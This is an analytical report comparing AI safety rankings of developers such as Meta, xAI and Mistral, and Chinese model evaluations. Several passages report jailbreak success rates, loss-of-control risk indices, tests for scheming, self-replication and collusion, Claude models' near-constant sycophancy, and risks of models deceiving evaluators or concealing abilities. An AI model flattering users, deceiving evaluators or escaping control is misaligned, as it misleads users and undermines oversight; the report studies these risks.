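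The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with two improvements. Meta's updated safety framework gives more detail on how the company identifies risks and on threat modelling, which means working out how someone could use a model to cause a particular harm. The company's bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, now cover catastrophic risks. The table below lists Meta's grades and some of the reviewers' reasons.

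| Domain | Grade | In Meta's favour | Against Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | C- | Strong threat modelling | Undisclosed thresholds; weak treatment of chemical and biological risks |
| Risk Assessment | D+ | More internal and external testing; wider bug bounties | No tests for manipulation |
| Governance and Accountability | D+ | Reasonable whistleblowing policy | Suppression of dissent |
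| Information Sharing | D+ | More attention to the risks of advanced AI since a change of leadership | Weak disclosure; opposition to safety regulation |
| Current Harms | D- | – | Harm to children; incidents with sexual companion chatbots |
| Existential Safety | F | First signs of engagement with frontier risks | Inadequate provisions against loss of control |

Meta's tests of Muse Spark, the flagship model it released in 2026, show how much more it now documents about risk. Meta concluded that without safeguards the model would reach its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, because Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone carry out one of the attacks it had considered. It judged the risk with safeguards to be moderate or lower and released the model. It ran some of the tests on a version trained to be helpful without refusing, which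 gives a better idea of what the model can do. It ran its most sensitive tests on isolated computers without outside tools, and acknowledged that the results were therefore a lower bound.

Meta devoted about 35 pages to its chemical, biological and cybersecurity tests of Muse Spark. A safety report like this mainly describes what a model might do, so it doesn't replace a technical report on how the company built the model, which Llama 4 lacked. FLI's reviewers still found Meta's disclosure weak in 2026. Meta published neither the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message) nor a specification of how its models should behave.

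### How one company gets a C-, a D- and an F

Meta's grades differ so much because each domain depends on different evidence. For Safety Frameworks, the reviewers read what Meta had published about how it would manage severe risks. Only five of the nine companies had published a framework, so Meta could come fourth with a flawed one. The reviewers objected that the framework narrows the range of risks it covers and gives the board no power over model releases. Meta had also weakened its earlier commitment to pause development.

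The Current Harms domain covers safety benchmark results, protections for users' privacy, and incidents involving the company's products. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a jury finding of $375 million against it. A company can't undo such incidents by improving its framework. Meta did worse in this domain than Z.ai and Alibaba, neither of which has published a framework.

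The F for Existential Safety reflects how little Meta has done to prepare for AI systems that could escape human control. The domain's four indicators are the company's strategy, its monitoring and control of the models it uses internally, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher mainly because of their research records and their support for outside researchers, although the reviewers found that none had an explicit safety strategy. Meta's framework now has provisions on loss of control, but the reviewers thought they were far from enough.

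Within the governance domain, Meta shows a similar gap between policy and conduct. The reviewers thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but they marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of the company.

Meta's overall D+ falls between these results. It would rank fourth of the nine companies on frameworks alone and tie with DeepSeek for sixth on current harms alone. This is much of the reason SaferAI rated Meta more favorably than FLI did in 2025.

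### The EU Code and the turn to closed models

Meta has responded to the raters partly by cooperating with them. It submitted a report to the FMTI team in 2025 and answered FLI's survey in 2026.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Wan and colleagues report that Meta did not sign it, xAI signed in part, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the companies that signed in full. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

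Meta's refusal has little direct effect on its place in the rankings. Signatories scored about 11 points higher on average in the FMTI than other companies, but Wan and colleagues think the Code came too late to have influenced the scores. In FLI's index, signing is one of ten indicators in Information Sharing. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally, moving from the worst possible mark to the best on this one would add only about 0.07 to a company's overall score. In July 2026, the gaps between Meta and its neighbours, Google DeepMind above and Z.ai below, were much larger than that, so signing would not have changed its place.

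Meta's turn towards closed models could matter more. Unlike the Llama models, Muse Spark did not come with downloadable weights. No edition of the FMTI has come out since Muse Spark's release, but the 2025 results suggest which points Meta could lose if its next flagship is also closed. Meta would lose the point for releasing weights, and it might lose its three points for information about the model itself, since six of the eight companies with closed flagships earned no points for that information. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, Mistral's flagship changed from an open model to a closed one, and Mistral lost all 15 of its points for what goes into a model. Releasing smaller open models would not necessarily help Meta, because the FMTI scores only the flagship.

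Meta would not automatically lose any of these points. Writer also has a closed flagship and scored 72, more than twice Meta's score. Meta could also make up for some of the points it lost by keeping the weights closed if it tested its next flagship for risks before release, published the results at the time of release, and showed how well its safeguards worked. Only four of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition did the first two, and Meta was not one of them.

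Closed weights might also help Meta's grades from FLI, which asks whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by training it further. A company can restrict such training on a model it hosts, but not on a copy someone has downloaded. Any benefit so far has been small, since Muse Spark was already Meta's flagship when the reviewers gave the company a D- for current harms.

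## xAI: credit for documents, penalties for conduct

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok models, which people can use in a separate app or on Musk's social network, X. Meta took fourth place from xAI in FLI's July 2026 index. xAI fell to seventh and was the only American company to fail, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

| Date | Ranking | xAI's result |
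|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | SaferAI | 18% |
| July 2025 | AI Lab Watch | 3% overall; 28% for sharing information about risks |
| December 2025 | FMTI | 14 points, tied for last of 13 |
| December 2025 | FLI | D (1.17), 4th of 8 |
| July 2026 | FLI | F (0.65), 7th of 9 |

### Which documents earn credit

SaferAI gave xAI 18% in July 2025, up from a far lower score in October 2024. It based the 18% only on what xAI had written about managing risk and did not take into account how little the company disclosed about Grok. In SaferAI's later study, xAI scored 16%, just below the median.

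xAI last updated its framework in August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute describes its contents. xAI defines a catastrophic event as one that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It sets numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, whereas most companies describe their thresholds only in words. It also lists five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon on which Grok must not give detailed help.

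FLI's reviewers found some of this useful, but they called the thresholds "effectively non-binding" because xAI does not say what it will do if Grok crosses one, who would decide, or who would check the decision. In July 2026 they gave the framework a D, one step above the D- they gave Z.ai and Alibaba, which had no framework.

Raters also disagree about how open xAI is, and comparing it with Meta shows why.

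| Rating of disclosure | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch, sharing information about risks | 28% | 0% |
| FLI, Information Sharing, December 2025 | C | D- |
| FLI, Information Sharing, July 2026 | D | D+ |
| FMTI, total | 14 | 31 |

AI Lab Watch gave credit for sharing information about incidents, risks and capabilities, and Stein-Perlman thought companies should keep some capabilities research private. The FMTI gives credit for a much wider range of disclosures, including training data and how people use the model. According to Stanford CRFM, xAI earned no points on the index for basic information about its model. xAI also did not send the researchers a report.

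FLI gives credit for some things that carry less weight in the FMTI. xAI has published some of Grok's system prompts, and Anthropic is the only other company of the nine in the 2026 index to have done the same. FLI also gives xAI credit for partially signing the EU's Code of Practice.

xAI's good result for sharing information had little effect on its total at AI Lab Watch, because the category counted for only 8%. In the version of the scorecard dated 13 July 2025, which differs slightly from the one used for the sums given earlier, xAI had 3% overall and Meta had 5%. Sharing information supplied about 2.2 of xAI's 2.9 points before rounding. If the category had counted for 14%, with the others reduced in proportion, xAI would have passed Meta.

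### Where xAI lost points in 2026

xAI's overall score in FLI's index fell by 0.52 between December 2025 and July 2026. The table sets the main criticisms beside the domains they bear on most. Linking the unanswered survey to two of the domains is an inference from the survey's questions.

| Criticism | Domain | Grades, Dec 2025 and July 2026 | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Current Harms | F, F | New conduct |
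| Gaps in dangerous-capability tests | Risk Assessment | D, D- | Mostly missing information |
| Thresholds without consequences | Safety Frameworks | D+, D | A flaw in an older document |
| Unanswered survey | Governance and Accountability | D, F | Missing information |
| Unanswered survey | Information Sharing | C, D | Missing information |
| No evidence of a meaningful safety team | Existential Safety | F, F | Missing information or missing work |

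Governance and Information Sharing each fell by a full letter. Together they account for about three quarters of the fall visible in the letter grades.

### The Grok images

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The Future of Life Institute cites a Bloomberg report of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on X over one day. It also cites researchers' estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 of children. The 3 million estimate works out to at least 8,900 images an hour, the same order of magnitude as Bloomberg's figure.

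On 4 January the company warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. On 15 January it announced measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. Investigators then found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. In March, three teenagers filed a class action alleging that Grok's image generator had used their photos to produce child sexual abuse material.

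FLI's reviewers cited the images when criticising xAI, but the scandal can explain only a small part of its fall. xAI already had an F for Current Harms in December 2025. FLI appears to give an F to any average below 0.7, so xAI could lose less than 0.7 points in that domain, which would lower its overall score by less than 0.12. Its average for Information Sharing must have fallen by more than 0.7, because its grade dropped from a C, which starts at 2.0, to a D, which ends at 1.3.

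The images may still have kept xAI from improving its score. In July 2026, Google DeepMind got a C for Current Harms, although Grok matched or beat Gemini in the four published sets of model tests. If xAI had also received a C, its overall score would have been between about 0.87 and 1.03, roughly level with Alibaba and Z.ai or slightly ahead of them, but well behind Meta. xAI probably could not have expected more than a C, because Google DeepMind watermarks its models' output and FLI found no watermarking by xAI.

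FLI's new indicator on military use probably mattered less. xAI supplies Grok to the US Department of Defense, but the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. FLI's evidence on xAI's military work is also inconsistent. FLI describes xAI in its summary as committed to military AI "without ideological constraints", but attributes that phrase to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in its detailed evidence.

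### Missing tests and missing answers

For xAI's Risk Assessment grade, FLI relied on the model card for Grok 4.1, which xAI published in November 2025. The test results FLI cites take up only three pages of the card. xAI tested the model's knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and whether it deceives or flatters users. xAI reported no tests of whether Grok can do AI research on its own, a gap that one reviewer singled out. It also did not assign the model a risk level.

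xAI gave few details of how hard it had tried to bring out the model's dangerous abilities. It tested versions without safeguards, but it did not report giving the model extra computing time or specialised tools, as Meta and OpenAI did in their tests. Nor did it say whether outsiders had tested Grok before release. A reader therefore can't tell whether xAI skipped this work or did it and kept the results private. FLI marks the company down in either case.

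xAI pays outsiders up to $20,000 for reporting security flaws, but its rules exclude problems with how the model behaves. This exclusion is clearly a choice, and it weakens xAI's testing. Someone who found a way to make Grok give dangerous advice, for example, would not qualify for a reward.

xAI also failed to answer FLI's survey for the first time. It had answered for the December edition, as had four of the other seven companies, according to Fortune (2025). FLI devotes 16 of its 35 questions to whistleblowing, which is also the subject of three of the four Governance indicators. In 2026 only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, so a company without a public policy had most to lose in this domain by staying silent. Answering the survey is also an indicator in its own right under Information Sharing.

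The missed survey can't be the whole explanation, though. Z.ai did answer in 2026, and its Governance grade also fell from a D to an F and its Information Sharing grade from a C- to a D. DeepSeek lost 0.55 points overall, slightly more than xAI. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined between the Future of Life Institute's December summary and its July report, so some of these declines may come from stricter grading.

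Stricter grading could also explain why the grade for xAI's framework fell from a D+ to a D. xAI had last updated the framework in August 2025, well before the December edition, so the document had probably not become worse. The underlying average may also have fallen very little.

### Whether document-based ratings were too generous

SaferAI's July 2025 ratings put xAI only two points behind Google DeepMind, but FLI's evidence from 2026 suggests a larger difference in how the two companies managed risk. Google DeepMind had outside firms test Gemini in four areas of severe risk and published results on the model's ability to do AI research, while xAI reported neither.

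SaferAI can reply that it claims to rate only commitments, and the 18% it gave xAI was already a low score. The image scandal also falls outside what these frameworks cover. xAI's definition of a catastrophe starts at a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, and Anthropic and OpenAI define severe harm in similar terms. xAI could have written a flawless framework of this kind without mentioning sexualised images, so the scandal doesn't show that 18% was too high.

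The scandal does give a reason to read xAI's commitments closely. Its 15 January announcement concerned the Grok account on X, but the remaining loophole was in the separate app, so xAI may have done what it announced while people went on making the images. Its framework has a similar weakness, because xAI could let Grok cross one of its thresholds without breaking any promise. A rater can find this weakness without evidence of conduct, and SaferAI's indicators cover whether crossing a risk threshold triggers a specific safeguard.

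FLI's decision to place xAI fourth in December 2025 is harder to defend on these grounds, because FLI sets out to grade how responsibly companies develop and deploy AI. xAI was only 0.05 points ahead of Z.ai, and it owed that lead to what it had published. It received a C for Information Sharing, the same grade as Google DeepMind, and a D+ for its framework, the same as Meta. Without those two domains, xAI would have come last of the eight, even before anyone had reported the images. Its remaining letter grades average 0.5, while every other company's average more than 0.8.

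## American and Chinese developers in Chinese evaluations

Several Chinese organisations test AI models or collect companies' safety pledges, but none of the main ones ranks developers on safety as FLI does. Chinese evaluators therefore appear not to have confirmed or disputed Anthropic's first place in the Western ranking. Some of their tests include American models, though, so a partial comparison is possible.

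Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, monitors the risks of models from 15 developers. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) has built a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) runs its own tests and serves as the secretariat of the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), which publishes safety commitments for companies to sign. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT is a think tank under China's industry ministry and has a central role in setting national AI standards.

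| Evaluation | What it assesses | Names companies or their models? | Includes American models? | Ranks companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI's risk monitoring | Models, in four areas of severe risk | Yes | Yes | No, but it compares model families |
| Beijing-AISI's benchmark | Models, across many kinds of risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| CAICT's tests | Models and AI products | Sometimes | Not in its July 2025 tests of coding models | No |
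| AIIA's safety commitments | Companies' accounts of their own practices | Yes | No, Chinese companies only | No |

Two Chinese report series do not assess companies, though they could be mistaken for rankings of developers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses 22 indicators to assess how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of advanced AI, and it warns against reading the results as a ranking of those countries. Concordia AI's series surveys AI safety research and policy in China. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), for example, counts nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety and identifies 11 key research groups.

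### Concordia AI's results for American and Chinese models

Concordia AI launched its monitoring platform with a report on the third quarter of 2025, which it summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Concordia AI gives each model a capability score and a safety score, which partly reflects how often the model refuses harmful requests. It also tracks a Risk Index for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of human control.

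OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had a consistently low Risk Index in all four areas. The index for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early in the year and then fell in three of the areas. Concordia AI reported no such pattern in the fourth, loss of control. Loss-of-control risk increased sharply for xAI's Grok, as did biological risk for Tencent's Hunyuan.

One test used 31 jailbreak methods, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. 40% of the models scored above 80, and a fifth scored below 60. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80.

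These results match FLI's top two companies, and Grok's rising risk fits xAI's low ranking. They give less support to Google DeepMind's third place, because Concordia AI did not include Google's Gemini models in its low-risk group. The comparison is limited because Concordia AI described trends for selected model families and did not rank all 15 developers, so a rank correlation can't be calculated. FLI's index also doesn't cover Tencent or MiniMax.

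Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, found two American model families the least risky, which is decent evidence against national favouritism. It is weaker evidence that the order in Western rankings is correct, because Concordia AI uses several tests that American researchers designed, including one of the cyberattack tests, which Meta created. Raters that rely on similar tests may miss the same risks.

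Concordia AI also agrees with FLI that the general standard is low. On one test of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused to answer more than 80% of the questions, while 35% refused fewer than 20%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were far more capable than other models but had about the same safety scores.

The positions of the model families may have changed since then. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

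### Beijing-AISI's benchmark

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Beijing-AISI's benchmark, whose tests include jailbreaks and the behaviour of models that act on their own. Intelligibberish's blog post *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026) summarises some of the results. Jailbreak attacks almost never succeeded against Claude models but succeeded more than 30% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Llama had refused nearly every harmful request when the testers asked directly, so a test that used only direct requests would have made it look safe.

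Claude's good result again matches Anthropic's first place in the Western rankings. Google's and Meta's models did about equally badly against jailbreaks, whereas FLI puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. These results contradict each other only weakly, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was a faster, cheaper alternative to Google's flagship, and a single model's resistance to jailbreaks is little evidence of how its developer assesses risk or governs itself.

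No model passed every test in the benchmark. Despite Anthropic's high rank, Claude models often failed the tests of autonomous behaviour and were almost always sycophantic, meaning that they told users what they wanted to hear.

Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests models for severe risks, including self-replication and collusion between AI systems, and sorts the models into three zones. Green-zone models are suitable for routine release with monitoring, yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards, and developers should suspend work on red-zone models or not release them. In an early round, every model was in the green or yellow zone. Zones like these show whether a model meets the tester's own standard, but many developers get the same result.

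### CAICT's tests and certificates

CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) in Jeff Ding's newsletter, ChinAI. In July 2025 it published tests of 15 coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model a controllable risk, three low, nine medium and two high. These totals don't show which company did best. Even a full breakdown would reveal little about how DeepSeek compares with Alibaba or Z.ai, because only two of its models were tested.

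CAICT does not name the models in most of its other published results. For instance, it reported that attacks raised the rate of harmful output from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model by 200%. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a report on AI safety governance, gives rates of hallucination (a model's invention of false information) only for whole groups of models. Language models hallucinated in more than 10% of their output, and multimodal models, which also handle images or sound, in more than 30%. These figures cannot be used to compare Qwen with DeepSeek.

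For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. The tests cover AI smartphones and coding tools as well as models. FLI grades companies whether or not they cooperate, but a company that expects to do badly at CAICT can choose not to register, so a list of certificate holders would not be a ranking of the industry.

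CAICT also acknowledges that Chinese testers have not agreed on methods, data or measures, which it says makes results from different organisations hard to compare.

### The safety commitments and who kept them

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the AIIA's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out how similar these are to the Seoul commitments. In both, companies promise to red-team their models for severe threats (attack them to find weaknesses), to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal structures for security. SaferAI's study leaves DeepSeek out, so someone who read only that study might wrongly assume that the company had made no comparable promise.

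CAICT, which drafted the Chinese commitments, reports that 22 companies have now signed them and that 18 published accounts of their practices in July 2025. The accounts cover risk management, model security, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research on frontier safety. Some of the other four companies may have signed after July, so they did not necessarily break their commitments. Publishing an account also does not prove that a company kept its commitments. Nobody in China appears to have scored these accounts the way SaferAI scores safety frameworks.

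CAICT, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others released an expanded version of the commitments in July 2025. According to Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, the new version adds promises to guard against frontier risks and to cooperate internationally. CAICT said it would work with the signatories on further disclosures and on tests to verify what they do. If CAICT published the results by company, readers could compare each company's promises with its performance, which they can't do with SaferAI's scores.

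### What Chinese and Western evaluators count

CAICT's report describes the AIIA's benchmark as a test of content security, data security and ethics that helps keep models within legal limits. CAICT's examples for dangerous capability testing are two American organizations, the Frontier Model Forum and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

Content security means preventing output that Chinese law forbids. Some of that output, such as instructions for committing crimes, would concern any safety rater. But the law also forbids some political content, so a model could lose marks in China for an answer that no Western rater would penalise. The tests can also cover the reasoning a model writes before its answer. CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, found that 6% of the reasoning in a version of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, and they called this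 a new type of content security risk.

Chinese companies also have to complete a safety assessment and file their generative AI services with the authorities before launch. They must add both visible and hidden labels to what their models generate. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of one campaign by the internet regulator dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke its rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content.

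None of the four Western rankings has a category for compliance with filing rules. Adding one would probably do little to distinguish Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, because all three must comply to offer their services to the Chinese public. Western and Chinese assessments have more in common on labelling, since FLI gives credit for watermarks.

FLI assesses several things that the AIIA commitments leave out. Whistleblowing, the main subject of FLI's Governance domain, is not one of the six subjects in the Chinese companies' accounts. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese developers have no whistleblower policy. FLI also grades companies' strategies for existential safety. Concordia AI does related work by testing models for signs of losing control, but testing a model can't show whether its developer has such a strategy.

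A deeper difference is who should receive the information. FLI and the FMTI reward companies for informing the public, while Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities and not to the public. Colville gives the example of Z.ai, which published a list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, but later removed it and said future findings would appear in state databases. A company could therefore meet all its reporting duties in China and still get a low grade from FLI for Information Sharing.

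Chinese companies publish very little about their safety tests. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021. It found safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results by launch. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, and it acknowledged that the Chinese companies could have run tests privately. Its count is better evidence for FLI's low disclosure grades than for any conclusion about how carefully these companies test.

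The two sets of criteria may be converging. China's latest AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, lists risks that models will deceive evaluators, conceal their abilities or take control of outside resources without permission. However, SemiAnalysis notes that the framework creates no mandatory duties tied to a model's capabilities. China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users.

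### The raters' ties to government, industry and one another

CAICT has close ties to the government and the companies it tests. It drafts standards and safety commitments, runs tests, and answers to a ministry responsible for industry. In its governance report, it thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for their support and presents Alibaba's approach to risk as an example for others. These ties give it good reason to avoid publishing a ranking that puts one of them last. However, it did rate two of the 15 coding models as high risk, so it isn't simply promoting Chinese companies.

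Other evaluators also have official ties. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs a standards group on AI safety. The group's vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity response centre, a research institute of the police ministry, a state centre for testing information security, and CAICT. Several of Beijing-AISI's researchers are from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution.

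The China AI Safety and Development Association describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It dates from February 2025, according to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2025). CAICT is a member, but the tests above come from individual organisations, not the association as a whole.

Western raters also have commitments. Axios points out that FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, which may help explain why it grades existential safety as a separate domain. A reader who cares mainly about fraud or privacy would have reason to weight the domains differently, though FLI's focus doesn't make its grades wrong. Its results show little sign of favouring American companies, since it placed xAI below both Alibaba and Z.ai.

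The two groups of raters also overlap. Yi Zeng, who co-authored the Beijing-AISI benchmark, sits on the panel that grades companies for the Future of Life Institute (FLI). He also co-led the World Internet Conference report, to which SaferAI staff contributed alongside employees of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax. FLI keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Zeng grades Chinese companies differently from the other reviewers.

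Concordia AI has similar connections. Its Brian Tse and FLI's Max Tegmark both served on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on AI safety research. Tse also co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) with SaferAI staff. Concordia AI and FLI agree that Anthropic and OpenAI lead, but both belong to an international community that shares many concerns about catastrophic risk. CAICT's view would be more independent, but it has not published tests that compare American companies with Chinese ones.

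China may eventually get something closer to a ranking of developers' practices. In April 2026 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, listed an assessment of "AI security capability maturity" among its priorities for the year. Maturity assessments usually grade an organisation's procedures, so this one could give Chinese evaluators a common scale for companies as well as models.

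## Mistral and the question of open model weights

Mistral, the leading European AI developer, has done badly in both rankings that cover it. Its FMTI score fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025, the largest drop among the nine companies in both editions. It first appeared in FLI's index in July 2026 and came last, with 0.33 points. Mistral objected that FLI's index does not suit the way the company develops models. Since Mistral releases open-weight models, its objection raises the question of whether any of the rankings should add or deduct points when a company lets anyone download its models.

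### What FLI's reviewers held against Mistral

Mistral got an F in five of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) six domains and a D- in Information Sharing. Much of this reflects missing information. Mistral still hadn't published a safety framework by June 2026, and the reviewers gave it only slight credit for signing the Seoul commitments. For Risk Assessment, FLI looked for tests of Mistral Large 3 on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous AI research, scheming, and manipulation, but found no mention of any.

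Mistral also didn't answer FLI's survey. "We reached out many, many times," FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told AFP in a story carried by NDTV. The silence probably hurt Mistral most in Governance and Accountability, a domain it failed. The reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the silence there. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported Mistral for retaliating against a whistleblower.

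Other criticisms concern what Mistral has done. Its model, like DeepSeek's, performed much worse than other companies' models on safety benchmarks. Its leaders play down the risks of frontier AI, and the Future of Life Institute considers Mistral the most dismissive of the nine companies. Mistral also builds military applications. It presents this work as a matter of European sovereignty and disclaims responsibility for how customers deploy the applications.

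### Testing Mistral's reply

NDTV reports Mistral's reply in one sentence, without the company's reasons. It adds that Mistral makes open models, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and this is presumably the difference Mistral had in mind. A developer that hosts its own model can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban users, but it can't do any of this for a copy that someone has downloaded. Mistral Large 3 is an open-weight model, so the objection is at least relevant to FLI's grades.

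But few of FLI's 37 indicators depend on this kind of control. The table lists the main ones that do and several that don't. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, which can remove its safeguards.

| FLI indicator | Domain | Can a developer meet it for a downloadable model? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning | Current Harms | No, because users can retrain their own copies |
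| Watermarking | Current Harms | Reliably only where the developer hosts the model |
| Risk treatment, including safeguards and monitoring after release | Safety Frameworks | In part |
| Internal monitoring and control | Existential Safety | Yes, because it covers the company's own use |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Risk Assessment | Yes |
| Outside testing before release | Risk Assessment | Yes |
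| Whistleblowing policy | Governance and Accountability | Yes |
| Answering FLI's survey | Information Sharing | Yes |

The first three indicators can't account for Mistral's F. If a reviewer weights the indicators within each domain equally and Mistral scored zero on these three, full marks for fine-tuning and watermarking would raise its Current Harms score by two ninths of 4.3, adding about 0.16 to its overall score. Full marks for risk treatment would raise its Safety Frameworks score by a quarter of 4.3, adding about 0.18. Mistral's overall score would then be about 0.67, which is slightly higher than xAI's 0.65 but still an F.

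Other developers with open models have taken safety measures that Mistral has not. Meta already had a safety framework when its flagship was the open-weight Llama 4. Wan and colleagues credited four companies with publishing risk tests at release, and two of them, IBM and AI21 Labs, had open flagships. Alibaba and Z.ai, which also release open models, each got a C- from FLI for Current Harms, the domain that contains the fine-tuning indicator.

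Mistral might have a better argument based on capability. FLI requires its index to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, so Mistral may owe its place partly to its location. If its models are less capable than the leaders', they are probably also less useful to someone planning an attack, and Mistral could reasonably spend less on testing them. It would still have to publish some results to show this.

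The objection doesn't apply to Mistral's low FMTI score in 2025, because Wan and colleagues assessed Mistral Medium 3, a closed model.

### Two views of openness

On one view, releasing a model's weights is a form of transparency. Outside researchers can study the model without the company's permission and share what they find. Anyone with enough computing power can also repeat tests on the model to check the company's claims, which FLI can't do.

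On the other view, the most important point is that the developer can't take back an open-weight model. A developer can fix a flaw in a hosted model for every user at once. With an open-weight model, the developer can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old copies. The developer also can't see what they use them for.

Several FMTI indicators fit the first view. A company earns credit for releasing its weights and the code to train and run the model, giving a third party access to its training data, and publishing what others need to repeat its tests. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat their capability tests, and both had open flagship models.

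Other FMTI indicators are designed for developers that keep some control over their models. They cover how a developer prevents theft of the weights, how often it enforces its usage policy, and what people use the model for. An open developer can still earn most of these points, because the FMTI scores disclosure rather than control. A company that lacks some information can often get credit by admitting this and naming who has it. IBM earned four of the five points for usage data. IBM and AI21 Labs also earned the point for describing how they prevent theft, even though they give away the weights of their flagship models. Mistral earned that point too, but none of the other four points for safeguards added in training.

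FLI has no indicator for releasing weights. Its indicator on support for outside safety research, which counts giving researchers access to models, comes closest to the first view. Its fine-tuning indicator fits the second. FLI therefore penalises open release, but only slightly, because under equal weighting a company could lose at most about 0.08 points overall on the fine-tuning indicator.

AI Lab Watch did not cover Mistral, but its scoring appears to have leaned further towards the second view. Preventing misuse and preparing for extreme security made up about a quarter of the total score, and a company has little reason to guard weights it has already published. AI Lab Watch had no separate category for openness.

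### Whether open release explains the scores

Stanford CRFM reports that the five developers with open flagship models scored higher on average in the 2025 FMTI than the eight with closed ones, both overall and in each of the index's three parts. The table uses the companies' individual scores.

| | Open flagship (5 companies) | Closed flagship (8 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 50 | 35 |
| Median | 32 | 37 |
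| Lowest | 26 | 14 |
| Highest | 95 | 72 |

The open developers have a higher average score than the closed ones only because IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs scored 66. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored between 26 and 32, and the median open developer scored lower than the median closed one. The openness of a company's flagship model did not reliably indicate whether its score was high or low.

Publishing weights directly accounts for only about 4 of the 15 points between the averages. Open developers get one point for the release itself, and on average they earned 3.2 of the four points for information about the model, compared with 0.5 for closed developers. Most of the remaining difference comes from what the companies chose to write about topics such as training data and computing power.

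Writer scored 72 with a closed flagship model, which is the best evidence that a company can be transparent without being open. It earned all nine points for computing power, about which most companies disclose very little. Wan and colleagues suggest that the kind of customers a company has explains its transparency better than openness does. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it and so have more reason to ask how the developer made it.

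Mistral's own fall in score is much weaker evidence about openness, because several things changed at once. In 2024 the researchers scored Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, and in 2025 they scored Medium 3, a closed one. Mistral lost the point for releasing weights because of this switch, and may have lost a few more for information about the model. The switch doesn't explain why Mistral lost all 15 of its points for what goes into a model, since it could have described the data and computing power used to train Medium 3 without releasing the weights.

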